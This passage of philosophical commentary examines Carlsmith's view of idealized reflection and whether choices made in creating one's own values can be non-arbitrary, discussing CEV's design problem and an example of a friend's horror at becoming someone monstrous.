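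The extrapolator can also ask what makes such a choice more than arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no full account of this, though he thinks a person creating her values isn't indifferent the way a shopper is between two identical tins. If Ana has reasons for choosing the farm, we can ask whether they would survive better information, and if she has none, her choice settles the matter no better than a coin toss would.

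Anyone who has to design the process in advance, as CEV's programmers do, can't wait for each person to survey her possible selves and decide whether to trust one. Deferring to people's present choices would itself be a choice of rule.

The extrapolator's best reply may be that ideal reflection should take into account attitudes like the friend's horror of Voldemort. If a process turns him into someone he finds monstrous, the theorist may have chosen a bad process. Carlsmith can accept this as a reason to look for a better one. But if the friend's horror counts because he refuses to give it up, the theorist can't show that it counts by predicting whether he would still feel it after some further process. He might lose it during that process, and he would still have to decide now whether to regard that as an improvement.
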